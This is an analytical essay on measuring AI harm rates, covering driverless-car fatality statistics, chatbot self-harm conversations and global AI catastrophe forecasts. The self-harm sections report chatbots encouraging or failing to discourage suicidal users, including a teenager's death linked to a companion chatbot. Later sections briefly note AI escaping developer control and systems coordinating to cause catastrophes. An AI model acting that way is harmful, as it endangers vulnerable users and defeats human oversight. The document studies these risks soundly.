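Driverless cars are still among the few AI systems with a good measure of exposure, which is the number of miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses California's mileage records for driverless cars, but has to estimate exposure to deepfakes from the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects. Chatbots also lack a measure comparable to miles driven.

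### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison of deaths, because it considers its mileage too low. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is:

**P(no deaths) = e^(−expected deaths) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%**

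A fleet with no deaths would therefore need about 272 million miles to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that its death rate is below the national average. Waymo had driven almost exactly that far by June 2026. A fleet that is safer than human drivers but still has some deaths would need many more miles. The table gives the mileage at which such a fleet would have at least an 80% chance of passing the same test.

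| True death rate compared with the US average | Miles needed | Multiple of Waymo's total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% lower | 570 million | 2 |
| 50% lower | 1.8 billion | 7 |
| 20% lower | 13 billion | 47 |

However, the national average does not match the Waymo studies well, because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts people killed, whereas they count vehicles in crashes. In the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, is twice the national death rate, and using it would halve every mileage in the table.

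Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Even at the higher human rate, only about one would be expected over that distance, so the absence of fatal crashes is weak evidence. Crashes that cause serious injury or death are more common, so it takes fewer miles to compare their rates. Waymo had about 3 such crashes through June 2026, compared with 58 expected from human drivers, though deaths may not have fallen by the same proportion.

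### A fault in every car

These calculations assume that one crash doesn't make another more likely. This is roughly true of human drivers, since one person misreading a road sign doesn't cause thousands of others to misread it. Waymo's cars share their software, so they can all make the same mistake.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because they could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. NHTSA said that every recalled car had the fault (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, and a new recall covered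 what appears to be the whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every five days. If they were independent, three or more would fall on the same day only about once in two years. Such a day suggests that the incidents were not independent but does not prove it, because the day was singled out only after the fact.

None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. The published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it was not designed to detect a fault on freeways. A low crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles is good evidence about situations the cars meet often, but not about a rare situation that all of them would handle badly. The rate also partly reflects older software, because Waymo combines miles from many versions.

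Shared faults also weaken the statistical evidence. If deaths came in groups of three, a fleet would need to drive three times as many miles without a death, about 820 million instead of 272 million, to provide equally strong evidence.

The size of the fleet limits the harm from such a fault, but it would not limit the harm from a failure in software that many industries share. If all 4,488 cars injured one person each on the same day, about 0.001% of US residents would be hurt. But Waymo's injury crash rate over its entire history would rise from 0.67 to about 17 per million miles, more than four times the human rate.

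## Chatbots and self-harm

A dangerous chatbot answer about suicide mainly threatens the person who receives it, and only a small minority of users discuss suicide with a chatbot. The whole world population is therefore not at risk, even though chatbots, unlike driverless taxis, are available almost anywhere with an internet connection.

### From 0.15% to 1.2 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the source of the best-known figures, estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people a week.

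ChatGPT's weekly users were about 10% of the world's 8.2 billion people, so the 1.2 million were about 0.15% of those users and 0.015% of humanity. The second share is ten times smaller only because its denominator includes the nine in ten people who didn't use ChatGPT that week.

The share of users can fall just because more people use the chatbot, as a war's intensity can fall when a distant ally joins and its population is added to the denominator. Another 800 million users who asked only about homework would halve the 0.15% share, but the number of users it represents would still be 1.2 million.

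OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users, who can each have many conversations, but heise online's *ChatGPT* treats it as a share of conversations and arrives at 1.2 million conversations a week. OpenAI's separate figure for messages is 0.05%, which also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Multiplying the weekly number by 52 does not give the number of people in a year, which could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, to 62 million, if nobody appeared twice.

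OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to detect most of the real cases. Suppose that 800,000 of 800 million users showed signs of suicidal planning. A system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else would flag 720,000 people correctly and about 480,000 by mistake, so 40% of the 1.2 million flags would be wrong. These error rates are invented, but they show how a tiny rate of false alarms among hundreds of millions of people can produce a large share of the flags.

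The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Some people bring up thoughts they already had, and a good answer may lead them to seek help. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it, and count any deaths it prevented or caused.

### A question in four parts

OpenAI's 0.15% describes only what users write. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how often chatbots' answers are harmful. They begin with a question in a fixed form, which asks how many harmful events happen, among whom or what, given what exposure, and over what period.

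The self-harm question covers conversations between US users and chatbots in which the user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The quantity of interest is the number of these conversations per calendar year in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behaviour, or fails to discourage them. Each such conversation counts as one harmful response. The definition is broad, since a bland reply that doesn't discourage self-harm counts the same as one that promotes it.

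| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per exposed conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Harmful responses became 1.7 times as common, but exposed conversations tripled, so harm per exposed conversation fell by 44%. The paper inverts this last ratio, which should be 0.33 ÷ 0.60, or 0.56.

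Mengesha and colleagues sort such results into four categories. A harm is "escalating" if exposure is stable or growing and the harm per exposure is growing. It is "mitigating" if exposure grows while the harm per exposure falls or stays level. If exposure shrinks, the harm is "concentrating" when the harm per exposure grows and "receding" when it falls. The figures in the table fit "mitigating", although an earlier version of the paper classified chatbots and self-harm as escalating.

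"Mitigating" can sound too reassuring, because the estimated number of harmful responses still rose by 1.6 million. OpenAI, for example, estimates that new safeguards reduced the rate of responses that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by 65%. If the number of exposed conversations tripled at the same time, the total number of these responses would still be 5% higher, since 0.35 × 3 = 1.05.

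### How reliable the fall is

Mengesha and colleagues have medium confidence in their estimates. They reserve high confidence for direct measurements, such as official crash reports, but here they had to combine indirect sources. They used surveys of chatbot use in place of company records of conversations. To estimate harmful responses, they also assumed that error rates from tests apply to ordinary conversations.

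OpenAI warns against that second assumption because it chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so the error rates are not typical of everyday use. In its automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. If the remaining 9% applied to all 12 million exposed conversations in 2025, there would be 1.1 million harmful responses instead of 4 million. GPT-5 appeared only in the second half of the year, so 9% is probably too low for the whole of 2025, but the comparison shows how much the total depends on the error rate.

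People also disagree about which answers are bad. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge responses about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

The percentage change from one year to the next may be more reliable than either year's total. If a survey overstates the number of conversations by half in both years, the error cancels when we divide one year's total by the other's. It doesn't cancel if the error changes between years. Publicity about lawsuits, for example, could change it by making people more willing to tell a survey that they discussed suicide with a chatbot.

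Mengesha and colleagues describe the uncertainty of each estimate with a factor, u. If the estimate is 12 million and u is 2, the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 6 million and 24 million. The change in harm per conversation depends on four estimates, two for each year. If all four have the same u and their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the change is:

**0.56 ÷ u² to 0.56 × u²**

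With u = 2, the interval runs from 0.14 to 2.2. A fall in harm per conversation is therefore plausible but far from certain, and the harm could have more than doubled. The fall would be clear only if u were less than about 1.34, which would put the whole interval below 1. Errors that affect both years alike would narrow the interval.

### When a conversation is a poor unit

Dividing deaths by the number of conversations gives a single worried question the same weight as months of daily messages. Mengesha and colleagues note that several people who died by suicide had confided in chatbots over thousands of messages. Safeguards may also work less well in long exchanges. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the company's efforts to keep them reliable in long conversations and across separate ones. OpenAI has since worked on safety summaries, which give the model relevant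 context from earlier conversations.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming a close relationship over several months with a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI. The paper classifies the main failure as overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, and points out that such an interaction can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. If the denominator includes only conversations in which someone seeks support for suicidal thoughts, it could miss much of such a relationship. Counting every user would include it, but would also add hundreds of millions of people who never became attached to a chatbot.

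Hours of use or the number of messages might be better denominators for this kind of harm, but a chatbot that encouraged people to keep talking would increase both. Its harm per hour could then fall while its users became worse off.

### Why databases record few deaths

Nobody knows what share of the 4 million harmful responses contributed to a death. If it were one in 100,000, they would have contributed to 40 deaths, and if it were one in a million, to 4. No evidence supports either rate, so the 4 million can't be converted into a death fraction comparable to those for epidemics and wars, whichever population is used as the denominator.

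Mengesha and colleagues looked for actual cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news articles that volunteers submit. A language model checked each entry against their question and found two matches in 2024, both suicides. Of the 12 matches in 2025, six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests, and three were broad accounts, such as a report of OpenAI's statement about its users.

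The model's estimate of the number of harmful events behind the 2025 entries ranges from 10,014 to 110,025. Six individual cases can't account for that many events, so nearly all of them must come from the broader entries. The estimate doesn't mean that the database recorded 10,000 deaths.

A death has to pass several stages to enter the database. Someone has to connect it to a chatbot, a record of the conversation has to survive, someone has to make it public, and a contributor has to notice and submit it. An editor then has to judge that it fits the database's definition. Mengesha and colleagues list six stages, starting with whether anyone detects the harm. If half the cases passed each stage, one in 64 would reach the database. A suicide has a good chance of being included if it leads to a lawsuit and national news, and almost none if the family never sees the conversations.

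The databases can also overcount incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically groups news articles about the same event in four-day windows, so a story that returns to the news months later can appear as a new incident.

Counts from the news may not rise and fall with the real number of events. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts from the news-based AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing driverless cars. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. California recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in any month. Chatbots have no comparable official record, so nobody can run the same check on reported suicides.

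### What reports can show without a full count

Jiao and colleagues gathered 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor, to study which kinds of harm and failure appear in public reports. Their results are counts of incidents, so they can't show how likely a child who uses AI is to be harmed.

Reports can still provide evidence about risk under some conditions. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, consider databases in which people report their own bad experiences with a particular system. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system. If the group is overrepresented among reports by a factor of β, and its number of reports per actual harm is at most b times the average, then:

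**the group's risk relative to the average ≥ β ÷ b**

Suppose teenagers were 8% of a chatbot's users but 40% of the people in reports of harm, so β is 5. If harm to teenagers was up to four times as likely to produce a report, their risk would be at least 1.25 times the average. If it was up to ten times as likely, we could conclude only that their risk was at least half the average, so the reports would not show that teenagers faced greater danger.

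The calculation requires the age mix of all users, which can't be derived from the reports, and an assumption about who reports. Both are hard to establish for chatbots. The assumption about reporting matters especially for teenagers because their deaths attract so much attention.

### Per conversation, user, teenager and resident

The next table shows the estimate of 4 million harmful responses in the United States in 2025 divided by four denominators. The number of users comes from a Pew Research Center survey, cited by Mengesha and colleagues, in which 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT. Out of about 260 million adults, that is 88 million people, not counting teenagers or people who used only other chatbots. The figure for teenagers assumes that 10% of the harmful responses went to people aged 13–17, but that percentage is invented.

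| Denominator | Size | Harmful responses per 1,000 | Who would need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed conversations | 12 million | 333 | A developer testing how the chatbot handles a crisis |
| Adults who have used ChatGPT | 88 million | 45 | A regulator judging how common the problem is among users |
| Teenagers | 21 million | 19 (illustrative) | A legislator considering age limits |
| US residents | 340 million | 12 | A health official planning national crisis services |

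The last three rows don't show the percentage of people who received a harmful response, because one person can receive several. The table also doesn't show that the rate is lower for teenagers than for adult users, because the teenage rate covers all teenagers, whether or not they use chatbots, and would double if they received 20% of the harmful responses instead of 10%.

The direction of change also depends on the denominator. Between 2024 and 2025, harmful responses fell from 600 to 333 per 1,000 exposed conversations but rose from 7 to 12 per 1,000 residents. A developer could reasonably conclude that the chatbots' answers had improved, while a health official had reason to prepare for more people who need help.

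The responses were all in the United States, so it would be a mistake to divide the 4 million by the world population, which would give 0.5 per 1,000 people. A world rate would require an estimate for every country. Such a rate might help compare the global burden of chatbots with that of other health risks.

A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenage suicides assisted by a chatbot, for which there would probably be few exact matches and many partial ones, such as adult suicides and attempts that the person survived. Including the partial matches would make a trend easier to detect, but the result would no longer be about teenage deaths.

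### A denominator that hardly changes

Voice-cloning fraud shows what can go wrong when the exposed population is defined too broadly. In these scams, a criminal uses AI to imitate the voice of someone the victim trusts, such as a relative asking for money. In an earlier version of their paper, Mengesha and colleagues counted every US adult reachable by phone as exposed, about 257 million people.

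Nearly all adults have had phones for years, so this denominator barely changes, and any clear rise in harm is also a rise in harm per exposed person. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 11 in 2022–2023 to 101 in 2024–2025, and the paper classified the harm as escalating.

That classification can't show whether the scams became more convincing or simply more common. If criminals made 20 times as many calls with cloned voices and deceived 10 times as many people, the chance of a call succeeding would have halved. A phone company would want to know the number of fraudulent calls, but nobody has a reliable count. The number of people with phones would suit a different question, such as what share of adults lost money to the scams in a year.

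The choice of denominator changed how the paper classified investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voices). The earlier version counted about 249 million adults with internet access as exposed and classified the harm as escalating. The revised version defined exposure by the number of attempted scams, found no good data on them, and changed the classification to "unclassifiable".

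### Building a stand-in for exposure

Driverless car companies record exposure directly, in miles. When nobody keeps such a record, researchers have to find something that rises and falls with exposure. Abraham and colleagues counted the stars, or bookmarks, that eight deepfake programs received on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Because people stop using old programs, each star loses half its weight every 24 months. A program that received 1,000 stars in January 2022 and another 1,000 in January 2024 would have a weighted count of 250 + 500 = 750 in January 2026.

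They then used a statistical model to predict how many deepfake incidents the AI Incident Database would contain each month. In simplified form:

**expected incidents = exposure × e^(a + b × search interest)**

The model estimates a and b from the data. Search interest, meaning how often people looked up "deepfake" on Google, stands in for media attention. Doubling the exposure doubles the expected number of incidents, so if weighted stars and incidents both double, the estimated risk does not increase. The model treats incidents beyond the expected number as a sign that the risk has grown.

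With these adjustments, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. The raw number of incidents didn't surge until 2023. The main result was the same when Abraham and colleagues made stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months instead of 24.

That check shows that the choice of half-life matters little, but not whether stars are a good measure of exposure. One person may bookmark a program and never use it, while another makes thousands of videos with it. If users moved from these eight programs to commercial apps, the denominator would exclude them, and the estimated risk would rise even if each deepfake was no more likely to cause harm.

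Surveys of chatbot use can show that more people talk to chatbots, but the number of conversations about suicide may grow at a different rate. OpenAI already searches conversations for signs of suicidal planning, so it could publish yearly counts of the ones it flags, by country and age group. These counts would still include false alarms and cover only one company's products, but they would measure conversations about suicide much more directly than surveys do.

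## AI catastrophes that could reach the whole world

Some forecasters worry about AI disasters that could kill people in every country, whereas crashes of driverless taxis and harmful chatbot conversations endanger particular groups. No such worldwide disaster has happened, so these forecasters start from past disasters. A forecaster who imagines "another Black Death" could mean the death of half a continent's population or of perhaps a tenth of humanity.

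In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a contest to forecast threats to humanity. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said that a catastrophe in the tournament meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

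### AI forecasts from 2022 to 2026

The tournament had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and then revised them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for a catastrophe caused by AI was 2.13%. The AI experts' median was several times as high.

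These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters had given AI advances that later happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups therefore seem to have expected slower progress, but they didn't necessarily underestimate the danger, which also depends on how well people control the technology.

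The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer forecasts from a survey in May and June 2026. Experts considered a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 2.13% |
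| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 10% |

The rows come from different groups answering different questions, so they don't show how anyone's opinion changed. In the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely, which is the figure the institute gives, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. If progress is rapid, the experts put the risk from all causes by 2100 at 15%, so they think AI would account for most of it.

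A 10% chance of a catastrophe is easy to confuse with the minimum share of humanity that the catastrophe would kill, which is also 10%. Multiplying the two gives 1% of humanity, or about 82 million expected deaths. The true expectation would be higher, because a catastrophe could kill far more than 10%.

The superforecasters of 2022 thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% compared with 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause human extinction (0.38% compared with 0.074%). Dividing the medians suggests, roughly, that they gave an AI catastrophe about an 18% chance of ending in extinction and a nuclear one about 2%. Several teams argued that it would be very difficult for anything to cause extinction, because some people live where almost nothing could reach them. One team pointed out that about 10,000 people live in uncontacted tribes,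 twice the number of survivors that the tournament's definition of extinction allowed.

All of these probabilities are less certain than their decimal places imply. Karger says that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the wording, but nobody had tested this when the tournament's results came out.

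### From 10% to 820 million people

About 8.2 billion people are alive now, so 10% of humanity is 820 million, nearly twelve times the number who died in the Second World War. The 10% figure rises as the population grows. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) equates one million deaths with 0.0118% of the population it expects in 2029, which would make 10% about 850 million.

The wording of the definition also affects how many deaths it requires. In the 2026 survey, a catastrophe means that over a tenth of everyone living on a given date has died within the next five years. Taken literally, this includes deaths from ordinary causes. About 62 million people die in an ordinary year, or nearly 4% of humanity over five years, so the definition would require only another 6%, or about 500 million deaths. Most forecasters probably took the 10% to mean deaths from the catastrophe alone.

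*By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), a long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks about population loss within five years. The site's forecasters give it a 35% chance. In five ordinary years, births exceed deaths by about 4% of the population. If births continued at the usual rate, a disaster would have to kill about 14% of humanity, or 1.2 billion people, to leave the population 10% smaller. The toll would be lower if births fell. The Metaculus forecasters therefore give a much higher probability than the tournament's experts to an event that is probably more severe.

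### Past disasters and the five-year limit

*Base Rates for Catastrophe*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, lists 17 wars, famines and epidemics that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than ten years. The table shows the five that killed the largest shares of the world's population, plus Fabiano's lower estimate for the Black Death. The last column assumes that deaths were spread evenly over each event.

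| Event | World share | Dates | Average in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death (Steinhardt) | 27.2% | 1346–1353 | 19.4% |
| Black Death (Fabiano) | 10% | 1346–1353 | 7.1% |
| Plague of Justinian | 14.9% | 541–549 | 9.3% |
| An Lushan revolt | 4.6% | 755–763 | 2.9% |
| Second World War | 3.1% | 1939–1945 | 2.6% |
| 1918 influenza | 2.2% | 1918–1920 | 2.2% |

No event on the list killed 10% of humanity and ended within five years. The two plagues killed more than 10% but lasted seven and eight years, and the population collapse in the Americas took more than a century.

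A forecaster could reasonably count only the worst five years of a longer event. Deaths were not spread evenly, so the death toll in those years would exceed the average in the last column. The Black Death would then easily qualify with Steinhardt's toll of 122 million, but that toll is doubtful because it is the geometric mean of 75 million and 200 million, the popular range whose upper end Fabiano considers nearly impossible. With Fabiano's 10%, it would qualify only if nearly all the deaths fell within five years. The plague of Justinian might qualify on Steinhardt's figures, but Fabiano found no natural catastrophe apart from the Black Death that came close to 10%. The historical record therefore contains at most two qualifying events, and possibly none.

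With so few cases, Steinhardt estimates the base rate from smaller disasters. *Base Rates for Catastrophe* was a draft, and the published version, *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, uses the same method. Since 1500, eleven disasters have each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about 0.02 a year. Among disasters of this size, the frequency falls roughly in proportion to the share killed, r:

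**yearly chance of a disaster that kills at least r ≈ 0.02 × (1% ÷ r)**

For r = 10%, the formula gives 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. None of the eleven disasters killed more than 3.1%, so this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. At that rate, we would expect about one such disaster since 1500. The chance of seeing none would still be about 35%, so the lack of one is little evidence against the estimate. But the formula includes disasters that take up to ten years to reach the threshold, so 0.2% is too high for events that must reach it within five.

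Steinhardt then adds 10 percentage points for AI, raising the 25-year risk from 5% to 15%. The 5% is based on history, but the added 10 points are a personal judgement about a technology with no comparable record.

### Legal thresholds without a denominator

Laws on advanced AI use much lower thresholds, stated as counts. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Most of the law's duties took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed it among the state's current laws in mid-November.

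AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted law, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

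A death count works well as the threshold for a legal duty because a developer can report an incident without first working out who was exposed, and the threshold stays the same as the population grows. Sixty deaths count equally in a village and in a large city, which makes sense if the purpose is to prevent both. But the threshold treats an accident that kills 60 people the same as one that kills 60 million. Because the law refers to a "single incident", 60 suicides that a chatbot contributed to in separate conversations would probably not count as a catastrophe.

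Some researchers define catastrophe by the number of deaths rather than the fraction of a population killed. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026), so these estimates are not directly comparable to the 2026 survey's 1% chance by 2030 under rapid progress. *Extinction of the human species* mentions Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's definition, which is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

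| Threshold | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | more than 50, including serious injuries | 0.0000006% |
| Survey of 272 experts | more than 1 million | 0.012% |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | 0.12% |
| XPT | 820 million | 10% |

Historical base rates differ greatly between these thresholds. Samotsvety counted four pandemics in the past century that killed more than a million people in a year, after adjusting for population growth. That rate of 4% a year implies a 33.5% chance of another within a decade. Steinhardt's formula gives about a 2% chance per decade of a disaster of any kind that kills 10% of humanity.

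The 2026 survey also included a smaller "harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this event a 62% chance by 2050, and gave a global catastrophe a 5% chance by the same date if progress is rapid. Reports that "experts expect an AI catastrophe" could refer to either event, so they need to give the threshold.

### An attack on one region

Forecasters in the 2026 survey most often expected a harm event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. If an attacker used AI to disable power, water and hospitals in a region of 50 million people, and 2% of them died before services returned, the one million deaths would be 2% of the region's population and 0.012% of the world's.

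The regional share is the most useful of these for planning. Engineers know which homes and hospitals depend on a power grid, so an analyst can define the exposed population before any attack.

Even if everyone in the region died, that would be only 0.6% of the world's population. An attack could pass the 10% threshold only if at least 820 million people were exposed to its effects, either because it hit many regions or because shortages spread. For example, if the region supplied most of another country's medicines, patients there would be exposed too. The estimate would need a separate death rate for them, because a shortage of medicines doesn't kill people at the same rate as a loss of clean water.

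### A pandemic started with AI help

A pathogen can spread far beyond where someone releases it, so the world share is the better measure for a pandemic. As with any new disease, the death rate among exposed people and the disease's reach need separate estimates. Doctors can learn about lethality from the first patients, but reach depends on how the disease spreads, how people travel and how quickly governments react.

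If a disease could reach 90% of humanity, infected 40% of the people exposed and killed 5% of those infected, it would kill 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 1.8% of the world's population. This is within the plausible range for the 1918 influenza, which also reached nearly the whole world. With the same reach and infection rate, a disease would have to kill about 28% of those infected to kill 10% of humanity.

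AI could affect the chance that such a pandemic starts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about epidemics that people cause, on purpose or by accident. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the median expert put the yearly risk of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed certain milestones. Over a decade, that would raise the risk from 3% to 14%. The experts also thought that AI safeguards and checks on synthetic DNA orders could bring the risk almost back to its original level.

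We can infer little about a global catastrophe from these forecasts, because 100,000 deaths are only 1/8,200 of the 10% threshold. Forecasters also disagree about larger events. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the 2022 tournament, biosecurity experts gave more than twice the superforecasters' probability that a pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity within five years.

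### A fault in a widely used model

If many services depended on one AI model, a faulty update could disrupt all of them at once, even without an attacker. The exposed population would be everyone who relied on those services, including people who had never used the model directly.

A failure of ordinary software in 2024 shows how hard it is to judge this population from the number of computers. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Tully and colleagues (2025) checked the networks of 2,232 US hospitals from outside and found disruptions at 759 (34%). CrowdStrike objected that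 the researchers had not confirmed that those hospitals used its software, so 34% may be too high.

The CrowdStrike outage affected a much smaller share of computers than of hospitals because the company sold mainly to large organisations, and a few failed machines can disrupt a whole hospital. The number of companies that run an AI model could be an equally misleading measure of its reach. Nobody has established a death toll for the outage, so it can't be used to estimate the death rate among exposed people.

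A fault can reach a huge population and still kill a tiny share of it. Suppose hospitals serving 2 billion people used the same model to check prescriptions, and an update made it miss one dangerous combination of drugs. If this killed one in 100,000 of those people, 20,000 would die, or 0.00024% of humanity. To pass the 10% threshold, the fault would have to kill 41% of the 2 billion. This is hard to imagine for a prescription checker, but less so for a system that controlled weapons or most of the food and water supply.

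Having several suppliers limits the reach of a fault only if their models fail in different ways. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial systems for text, images and speech. Some people were misclassified by every available system, and improvements to individual systems rarely reduced the number of such people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random errors on questions with four options. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

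These studies make it unsafe to assume that models will fail independently. However, they measured wrong labels and test answers, so they don't show that models would cause deaths at the same time.

Shared failures can make a catastrophe more likely without changing the average number of deaths. Imagine 100 regions, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI model fault that kills 1,000 people. On average, 1,000 people die a year, whether the regions use separate models or the same one. If they use separate models that fail independently, the chance that ten or more regions fail in the same year is less than one in 10 million. If they share one model and a fault hits them all, there is a 1% chance each year that 100,000 people die. Forecasts of catastrophes depend on this difference, which average deaths per year don't show.

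### Applying an old death rate to a connected world

Suppose a past epidemic could reach 25% of humanity and killed 40% of the people it could reach. It killed 40% × 25% = 10% of humanity. If a similar disease today could reach 90% of humanity and again killed 40% of the people it could reach, it would kill 40% × 90% = 36% of humanity, or almost 3 billion people.

The next table shows how the result changes if the disease has become less deadly.

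| Exposed death rate | World share with 25% reach | World share with 90% reach |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 5% | 18% |
| 11.1% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 4.5% |

If the event reaches 90% of people, a death rate of 11.1% among them is enough to kill 10% of humanity. The death rate could therefore fall by up to 72% from its old level and the wider reach would still make up for it. The 36% and the 10% both describe how severe the event would be if it happened, not how likely it is.

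The same calculation applies to an AI disaster only if the past event killed people in similar ways. An epidemic's death rate could inform a forecast about an engineered pandemic, but it would be a poor guide to a power failure, for which past sieges and famines are better comparisons. No historical death rate seems suitable for a hostile AI system that adapts to people's defences.

### Why old world shares may be too low

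Before modern transport, an ocean could protect most of humanity from a disaster. The Black Death never reached the Americas, so the denominator of its world death share includes millions of people who were safe only because no infected ship could reach them. Air travel has removed most of that protection against disease, and oceans never slowed the spread of software. CrowdStrike's update reached computers around the world in little over an hour. A forecaster who uses the world share from an old disaster without adjusting for reach assumes that the same barriers still exist.

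Steinhardt's study of past disasters supports the concern that an AI catastrophe could reach the whole world. An event can become global if it starts very large, as some climate disasters do, or if it has a way to spread. Pathogens spread by copying themselves, and armies by coordinating. AI systems can be copied and can adapt to new data, and developers can train them to work together, so Steinhardt expects them to make catastrophes more common. But many technologies have spread around the world and none has yet killed 1% of humanity within a decade by itself, which Steinhardt accepts as a reason for a lower estimate.

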